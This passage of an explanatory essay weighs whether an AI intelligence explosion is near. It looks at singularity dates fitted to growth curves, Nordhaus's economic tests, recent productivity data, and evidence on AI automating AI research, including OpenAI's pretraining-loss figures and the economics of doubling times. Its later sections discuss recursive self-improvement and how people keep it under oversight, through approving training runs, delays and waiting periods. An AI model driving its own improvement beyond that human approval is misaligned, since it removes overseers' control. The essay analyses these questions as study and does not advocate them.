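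His best example is matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a neural network. The school method for multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, the latest change would cut the number of steps to about a third (10,000 to the power 0.12 is roughly 3) if everything else stayed the same. But the exponent describes only how the number of steps grows as the tables get larger. It leaves out fixed overheads, which were so large in the earlier record-setting methods that nobody used those methods in practice. The result is a major theorem, but it would speed up AI only if somebody found a version with much smaller overheads.

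Being excellent at mathematics therefore doesn't automatically make an AI excellent at improving AI. The break-ins are even less direct evidence of that ability, although they do show that agents can work for many hours on a hard technical problem. Uneven ability also limits how much AI can speed up research. If half the time spent on AI research went on programming and mathematics, and AI made both instant, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

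Axios reported in August that people still did that other half, which included choosing the research goals, validating the results and overseeing the computing equipment. Anthropic expected that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. If Anthropic is right, AI could meet Good's condition for an intelligence explosion while failing Seth's test and most of Marcus's.

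## Singularity dates calculated from growth curves

Some people have tried to date the singularity without judging what machines can do. They fit a formula to something that is growing, such as the world's population or the number of AI papers, and look for the year in which the formula goes to infinity. This method takes the criterion of mathematical divergence literally, and only some kinds of growth can meet that criterion.

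### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. If it starts at *N*₀ and doubles every *D* years, then after *t* years it is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

This gets very large, but it is finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth follows a different formula,

*N*(*t*) = *C*/(*T* − *t*),

where *C* is a constant and *T* is a fixed date. As *t* approaches *T*, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and *N* grows without limit. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so doubling times keep shrinking.

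The two invented quantities below both start at 100 and reach 200 in year 50.

| Year | Exponential (*D* = 50) | Hyperbolic (*T* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 141 | 133 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 75 | 283 | 400 |
| 90 | 348 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 394 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 400 | No value |

The two curves stay within about 6% of each other for the first 50 years, so anyone with slightly inaccurate data would struggle to tell which kind of growth it showed.

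The first formula supports Seth's point that every position on an exponential curve looks like a turning point, because the next doubling always adds as much as all the growth before it. According to Live Science, Seth also thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. That is too pessimistic if growth is hyperbolic, because people can measure doubling times as they shrink. OpenAI's training results have improved faster since early 2026, which is the right kind of evidence, but a speed-up has to last through several doublings before it can distinguish hyperbolic growth from a temporary acceleration.

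### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a nearly hyperbolic curve to the number of people alive. Most population models assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions and get more out of nature, so they let the growth rate rise with the population. This assumption leads to the formula

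*N* = *K*/(*T* − *t*)^*k*,

which is the hyperbola above if *k* is 1. They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards, and obtained

*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion, close to the actual world population of about 3.0 billion. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion.

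| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The .87 in the date corresponds to mid-November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster chose the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday, and that the original paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Because that margin runs into 2032, the passing of Friday 13 November 2026 doesn't by itself refute the forecast, but the population figures do. Even if *T* is moved to the end of the margin and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 14.8 billion for 2020, almost twice the actual number.

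Population growth fell below the curve because part of the feedback loop stopped working. More people still produced more technology, but better technology no longer led to faster population growth, because couples who became richer and better educated chose to have fewer children. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s. By 1990 it had fallen below 2% a year, while the formula gave 2.7%. Yet Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, shows that the formula still gave roughly the right population until the 1990s. A total can therefore stay near a curve for about 30 years after the mechanism behind the curve has stopped working, so it is useful to check the growth rate as well.

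The three researchers' forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before, so it is unfair to say that they simply got it wrong. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, goes further and says that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some limit to intervene. The researchers' own paper is certainly playful. They run the formula backwards and calculate that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. But they also say that people would have to build a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to slightly more than two children, and that doing so would be extraordinarily difficult. Birth rates have since fallen in most countries without such a mechanism.

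### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, applied the same idea to AI. Pedersen admitted that the exercise was "unhinged", and published a countdown to a Tuesday in 2034 that was precise to the millisecond. He used five metrics, and for each he fitted

*y* = *k*/(*T* − *t*) + *c*,

where *k* and *c* set the scale and starting level of that metric and *T* is the date of the singularity.

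At first he looked for one *T* that suited all five metrics. The fit kept improving as he moved *T* further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant *T* is almost a straight line, and a straight line fitted most of the data well enough. He then checked each metric separately for a *T* that fitted it better than both earlier and later dates, and only one metric had such a date.

| Metric | Result | Could it have shown machine ability diverging? |
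|---|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | Straight line | No, because scores stop at 100% |
| Tokens per dollar, or how much AI text a dollar buys | Straight line | Hardly, because he took logarithms first, and it measures price |
| Time between major model releases | Straight line | No, because it measures how often companies publish |
| Share of code written by AI | Only two data points | No, because a share stops at 100% |
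| Papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint site arXiv | Curves towards 2034 | No, because it measures what researchers write about |

The date therefore depends entirely on the count of papers. When a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond. He says that using the one metric that produces a date is more honest than averaging five metrics to get a date that none of them supports. That is true, but someone who tries enough metrics and keeps whichever one curves upwards will eventually find a date by chance.

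The number of papers about emergence can rise because models do surprising things, because more people work on AI, or because the word has become fashionable. Pedersen accepts that he measured human attention, and concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people are "freaking out" at an accelerating one. His data don't establish that machines are improving at a constant rate. A straight line fitted to logarithms means exponential growth, and a test with a maximum score can't measure improvement beyond that score.

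The choice of metric matters even when two metrics describe the same events. Suppose the gap between releases is 100 days one year, then 80, 60 and 40 in the next three years. Plotted over time, the gap forms a straight line, but the number of releases per year (3.7, 4.6, 6.1, 9.1) forms a hyperbola that reaches infinity two years after the last of these figures.

### Why fitted dates are unreliable

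Von Foerster and his colleagues had almost two thousand years of data, but even that did not fix the date very well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a short online derivation of their model, notes that moving doomsday to about 2100 and changing *k* to 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit to data that include later population figures. Most of Pedersen's metrics cover only a few years, and one has as many data points as the formula has adjustable constants, so a hyperbola can be made to fit it perfectly.

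Hyperbolic growth also reaches physical limits well before the curve reaches infinity. Shendruk calculates that, under von Foerster's formula, the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data up to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. He suggests that this growth had to end once the time left before the singularity became comparable to a human lifetime.

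*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar argument about AI. Its "generation time" is the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop, for example from one model to the better model it helps to build. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose a new model always takes a month, and the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the next four times, the next eight times, and so on. After a year, capability has risen by a factor of about 3 × 10²³, which is enormous but finite. An intelligence explosion could therefore transform the world without capability ever becoming infinite.

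When a formula does give infinity, that shows only that the formula must stop applying before then. Pedersen describes his date as the point where the model breaks. But he then calls it the moment when people lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines, which a count of papers does not support. He also describes social disruption that he says is already under way, including 1.1 million layoffs announced in 2025, of which some 55,000 (about 5%) were explicitly attributed to AI. How worrying those 55,000 layoffs are does not depend on his curve.

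Yakovenko avoids the infinity but also relies too heavily on the shape of his formula. He replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall as steep as the rise, to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. The data up to 2023 show population growth slowing, but the steep fall comes from his choice of a symmetrical formula.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

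William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, took a more careful approach in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He first worked out what would make growth accelerate, then checked whether it was happening in the United States.

In his model, firms produce things with labour and with rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. Growth depends on how easily this capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their use of capital relative to labour when capital's relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their money on capital as it gets cheaper, and the scarcity of labour holds growth back. If it is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. The economy then consists mostly of information capital producing more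 information capital, and growth speeds up. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth took off after about 70 years.

Even in this model, output is finite in every year, although the growth rate keeps rising. Nordhaus therefore had to choose a threshold for the singularity, and he set it at economic growth above 20% a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years.

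The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has continued his work with a regularly updated set of 12 indicators, described in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The table compares his results with the lab's July 2026 ratings.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
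| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but the threshold is about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out, because the ratio might eventually fall |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence on three indicators |
| Official statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out for lack of regular data |

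Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His estimates of a century assume that past trends continue in a straight line, which anyone who expects AI to change the trend would deny. He himself called such projections primitive. His tests are still much better than a date fitted to a growth curve, because they measure the economy directly and he explained in advance why each result would count for or against acceleration.

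Stanford found strong evidence on two of its 12 indicators, mild evidence on four and neutral evidence on six, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". The lab simulates how each indicator might have moved if its earlier trend had gone flat after 2010, and rates the evidence strong if the real figure is higher than 95% of the simulations. An indicator can therefore be rated strong by continuing a rise that began long before ChatGPT, and the lab notes that both strong indicators did. The evidence was neutral for output growth and both measures of productivity growth, where an explosion would have to appear.

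### Growth and productivity in 2025 and 2026

Quarterly growth varies so much that a curve fitted to three selected quarters could give almost any singularity date. In the newest figures, US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth at 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

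The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. A month earlier the estimate was 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The estimate of growth over a full year was revised less, from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

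Productivity shows little sign of acceleration over longer periods. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. At that average, output per hour has doubled about two and a half times since 1947. Its doubling time has hardly changed, whereas hyperbolic growth would have cut it to less than a fifth of its 1947 level.

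The same release gives some support to Nordhaus's third test. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If everything else counts as capital's share, that share is now 47.3%. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share reached about 80%. He projected that the share would rise by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80% in about 70 years.

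Economists disagree about how much of the recent improvement comes from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued that a "productivity revival" was under way, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. This is compatible with his lab's neutral rating in July, because productivity can recover from a weak decade without leaving its historical range. The case against crediting AI with most of the improvement is that people were still using it for little of their work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts the share of working hours involving generative AI at 5.7% in mid-2025. Even if AI had made those hours 50% more productive, total output would have been less than 3% higher, with the gain spread over several years. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the figure is a poor guide to late 2026.

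Phil Trammell, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data". This is good evidence that an economic singularity has not arrived, but weaker evidence about what is coming. In a report, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving concluded that economic forecasting gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. The history of population growth suggests why. Growth slowed when wealth stopped producing more people, and with them more inventors. If AI can do research, companies could turn wealth into more researchers by buying computers, which would restore the link between wealth and invention. That would probably show up inside AI companies well before it affected national statistics.

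## Whether AI has begun to improve itself

Staff at AI companies already use AI to build AI, and nobody disputes that this creates some feedback. Good's argument also requires that the machine do the designing and that each improvement make the next one come sooner.

Researchers improve language models in a cycle. They pick a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it on expensive chips and interpret the result. Whatever proves useful goes into the next training run. AI could take over this cycle in stages.

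| Stage | What AI does | What people still do | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writes the programs that researchers ask for | Everything else | Yes |
| Running experiments | Carries out an experiment from a description and fixes what breaks | Choose the experiments and interpret the results | Mostly |
| Choosing experiments | Decides which experiments deserve computing time and what they mean | Set goals and check conclusions | Partly |
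| Building a successor | Takes a better model from first idea to finished training | Nothing essential | No |

### From writing code to choosing experiments

Crowcroft, a sceptic, told Live Science that OpenAI and Mark Handley, a professor of networked systems at University College London, had recently used AI agents to rewrite all the communication protocols in OpenAI's data centres. Large training runs depend on such software, so AI was improving part of the system used to produce AI.

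*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post, reports that Claude can match or surpass people at writing code and running experiments. Other evidence suggests that agents still leave a lot unfinished. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on a German AI site, describes SWE-CoWork, a test that takes place in a simulated company. The best coding agents passed almost two-thirds of the individual checks but fully completed only 8 of the 101 tasks, so someone still has to find and fix their mistakes.

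AI agents are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. According to KIberblick, the length of tasks that agents complete in half of their attempts has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

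Computing time is scarce, so it matters which experiments researchers run. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* calls the ability to pick the right experiment "research taste" and describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher with good taste learns more from the same chips.

In August, models were still worse than experienced researchers at a related task, judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The 92 pairs came from 50 proposals that experienced researchers had scored, discussed and scored again. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another expert and 50% for a coin toss.

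*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. It doesn't measure what the chosen research would achieve, which is more relevant to self-improvement. Companies have also released stronger models since August.

The blog post describes another way to compare people with Claude. Testers found moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and gave Claude only the record up to that point. A second copy of Claude, which could see what happened afterwards, then judged whose next step was better. This design favours the model because it leaves out the moments when the researcher was right. It can show that Claude would catch some human mistakes, but not that Claude would make fewer mistakes overall.

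### Why the loop has not closed

The companies' own documents show that AI was not yet building its successors unaided. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats it as something companies can still prevent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also puts the decisive change in the future. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wrote in November that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

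People were also still deciding when to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Such a rule would make little sense unless he thought these models sped up the research considerably.

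Investors and researchers are betting that AI will soon do much more to improve itself. According to Axios, Lilian Weng has joined OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has left to found Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first. These moves are evidence of what well-informed people expect, not evidence that anyone has succeeded.

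### When improvement runs away

Even an AI that built its successors alone might not cause an explosion. What matters is how long each doubling of ability takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last. The doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and so on, and the total approaches

12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

If AI ability first doubled in 12 months and each later doubling took 80% as long as the one before, ability would become infinite after five years, following the hyperbolic pattern that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to population. Physical limits would intervene first, but ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take only about 54 months. The same gain would take ten years if every doubling took 12 months, and 33 years if each took 1.25 times as long as the last.

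Economic models of research explain what determines this ratio. Let "ability" mean how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *r* be the number of times ability doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If *r* is 1, a doubling of ability requires twice the total effort. Once AI does all the research, a doubling of ability also doubles the effort that goes in each month. The next doubling then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but AI supplies the effort twice as fast, so it takes

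2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

times as long.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Total time if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 110 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | About 58 months |

Improvement therefore keeps accelerating only if *r* stays above 1. The model also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do part of it, doubling AI's ability does not double the total research effort.

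### Whether ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His best example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If improvements in AI also became harder to find, each generation of machines would have a harder problem to solve than the last.

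Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but his example doesn't show that *r* is below 1. Chip density doubled more than 20 times over those four decades or so, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings. That gives an *r* of roughly 5. If denser chips had automatically produced more chip researchers, each doubling would have come faster than the last. Progress stayed steady because companies had to hire the extra researchers, and better chips did not by themselves make researchers more numerous or capable. If AI did the research, improvements in AI would directly add research capacity.

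Chips are only an analogy for AI software, which may offer lower returns. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over the research, with a middle estimate of 1.2. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top. Davidson and Houlden guess that full automation has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

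These figures are partly judgement, and the middle estimate is so close to 1 that a modest error would change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson and Houlden agree with Thorstad that research gets harder, since they also expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits. They disagree with him about how much software can improve before the returns become too small, which nobody has measured.

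Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in the ratings of chess programs. That objection depends on the rating scale. A fixed gain in rating multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount, so the same progress can look linear in rating and exponential in odds. Measuring how much research a given stock of chips can do avoids this problem, because that is the quantity that feeds back into the self-improvement loop.

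In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If better data has to come from the outside world, faster thinking will help less than Good supposed. But AI can also write and filter training text. The results may also differ for the largest models, which use up to ten million times as much computing power as the small ones in the study.

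### Computing power as a bottleneck

A million AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how easily more researchers can make up for limited computing power, much as Nordhaus's result depended on how easily capital could replace labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers. In their basic model, more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, both were essential, and adding only researchers soon achieved little.

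If AI had good enough research taste to choose experiments that halved the computing needed for each result, a company could get as many results as it would by doubling its chips for experiments. Anthropic's disclosures also suggest that better methods can partly replace computing. Faisal reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. That figure covers only the training of the final models, though, and the experiments behind them may have used much more computing.

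In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms improve faster than companies can get chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. He thought prices might be rising, but that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to speed up progress much. Rising prices would be ambiguous evidence, since greater demand for AI would also cause them.

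### The bend in OpenAI's results

The most striking evidence of acceleration is in the figures that Pachocki published with his November post. They show how well 13 OpenAI models could predict text after pretraining alone, measured by "log-perplexity", or pretraining loss, where lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every word or word fragment in a text.

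A model that always gave the correct next fragment a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. The loss figures below come from Pachocki's post and, for GPT-4.5, from Kaplan's.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent chance given to each correct fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began solving major mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
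| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), who analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual rules relating loss to computing power, the decline should have slowed. The acceleration is what one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but it could have several other causes.

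The most persuasive alternative to self-improvement as an explanation is a backlog of human research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. About five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the biggest training runs take three or four months, so ordinary work could have produced both models. gw criticizes METR for leaving this explanation out.

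The earlier figures support gw. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A long stall followed by a quick recovery produces a sharp bend even if the average pace hasn't changed much. Loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, so the recent pace is less than three times that.

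The measurement may exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer fragments are longer, each is harder to predict, which could have hidden some of the earlier progress. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, but doubts this himself. He also reports that OpenAI admits its test text is small. That text comes from OpenAI's own code. Raschka mentions that companies can improve pretraining by adjusting how much code they include, and a model trained on more code would probably do better on this test without improving equally at everything else.

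Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against the computing power used in training, which would be the most useful addition. If OpenAI used much more computing power to train its 2026 models, the bend is little evidence of self-improvement. If loss fell much faster for the same amount of computing power, better methods must be responsible, and OpenAI could then say how many of those methods came from AI.

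### Loss and ability

Lower loss does not always mean greater ability. Kaplan compares OpenAI's figures with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. As Faisal reports, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but scores only 137. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which loss doesn't measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that among open models with the same loss, ability still rises about half as fast as it does for the best open models overall. Self-improvement could therefore happen in the later phases of training without affecting the loss curve.

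The opposite seems to have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers were trying to explain why loss had broken its trend while two indexes of ability had not. On 5 December, with less review than usual, they published the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. If so, a raw model could become much better at predicting text while the finished product improved at its usual pace. The runaway condition concerns the ability to do research, so an unbroken trend in ability is evidence against a runaway.

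AI progress sped up earlier, but in a way that doesn't look like a runaway. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* then compared several types of curve, including a hyperbola, by how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. That pattern suggests that a single change of method raised the pace once, whereas a runaway would keep raising it.

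The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about individual companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credited Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did. This explanation is plausible, but the data are sparse, and a second speed-up at either company would be harder to explain in the same way.

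### The forecasts for 2027

Pachocki bases his forecast on what happened in mathematics. KIberblick reports that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks ideas for improving pretraining could arrive in the same way, and that work on understanding and monitoring models would probably not keep up.

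The analogy is reasonable but imperfect. A computer can check a proof quickly and with little computing power, whereas finding out whether a promising pretraining idea works at full scale may take weeks on thousands of chips. A model that produced a hundred good ideas a day would soon produce more than could be tested.

Other experts have also brought their forecasts forward. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop. Experts who admit they underestimated AI deserve some attention, because they are giving up a position they defended in public. But 2027 is the early end of the forecast, and the runaway loop is only a possibility. These experts could be right about what is coming even if AI has not yet begun to improve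 itself.

### Frozen weights and old tools

Riemer and Peter think current AI cannot improve itself even in principle, because a model's weights are fixed before anyone uses it. They accept that models write training data and improve the software around them. But a smarter model needs another training run, with new data, thousands of chips and a lot of energy, and people start that run.

In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine, which designs another, and none of them has to change after it is built. Fixed weights would be a serious objection only if one machine had to keep rewriting itself. A model with fixed weights can write code, choose experiments and help to train its successor, so this process can continue from one generation to the next.

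The objection that people start each training run is stronger, but it concerns control more than speed. Someone who approves a run may have contributed nothing to its design. People can still slow the process by withholding approval, as Anthropic did for six weeks. If they imposed that delay before every doubling of ability, ability could not become infinite in a finite time, however quickly AI did the rest. But ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would involve only 60 weeks of delay, so AI could still make that gain in little more than a year if it did the rest quickly.

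Crowcroft objects that AI is one more tool for making better tools, like a compiler. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and programmers use compilers to write better compilers. This has never led to runaway improvement, because a compiler does only part of the job and people still decide what to build.

The share of the work that people still do limits how much tools can speed up the whole. If people do 10% of the original work at their old pace and machines do the rest instantly, the work goes ten times as fast, and if people do 1%, it goes 100 times as fast. While the human share stays well above zero, AI is a tool in Crowcroft's sense, and the speedup it can provide is limited. As the share approaches zero, that limit disappears and only chips and experiments hold progress back. Crowcroft accepts that the human share is shrinking, so his disagreement with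 the companies is partly about how soon it will become negligible.

### What would show that the loop had closed

The clearest test would be for a company to give its best model a fixed number of chips and ask it to produce a better model. People could stop the work but not suggest ideas, choose experiments or repair mistakes. A team of people using only older AI would get the same number of chips. If the model's successor was at least as good as the team's model, AI would have reached the last stage.

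Runaway self-improvement would require each model in a series to build a better successor, with each doubling of ability taking less time than the last on the same amount of computing. Three or four rounds would be enough to distinguish this from a single improvement in method, such as the introduction of reasoning models. The models would also have to become able to do more, because loss, a measure of prediction error, can fall without a matching rise in ability.

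Companies could publish weaker evidence much sooner. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants them to measure how much AI accelerates AI research, and to let outside auditors check the figures for models the public can't use. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also provide a natural experiment, because researchers would have to work without their newest model for those days. If their progress barely slowed, people and older tools must still have been doing most of the work. A sharp slowdown would show that the newest model had become hard to replace, although people might still be directing it.
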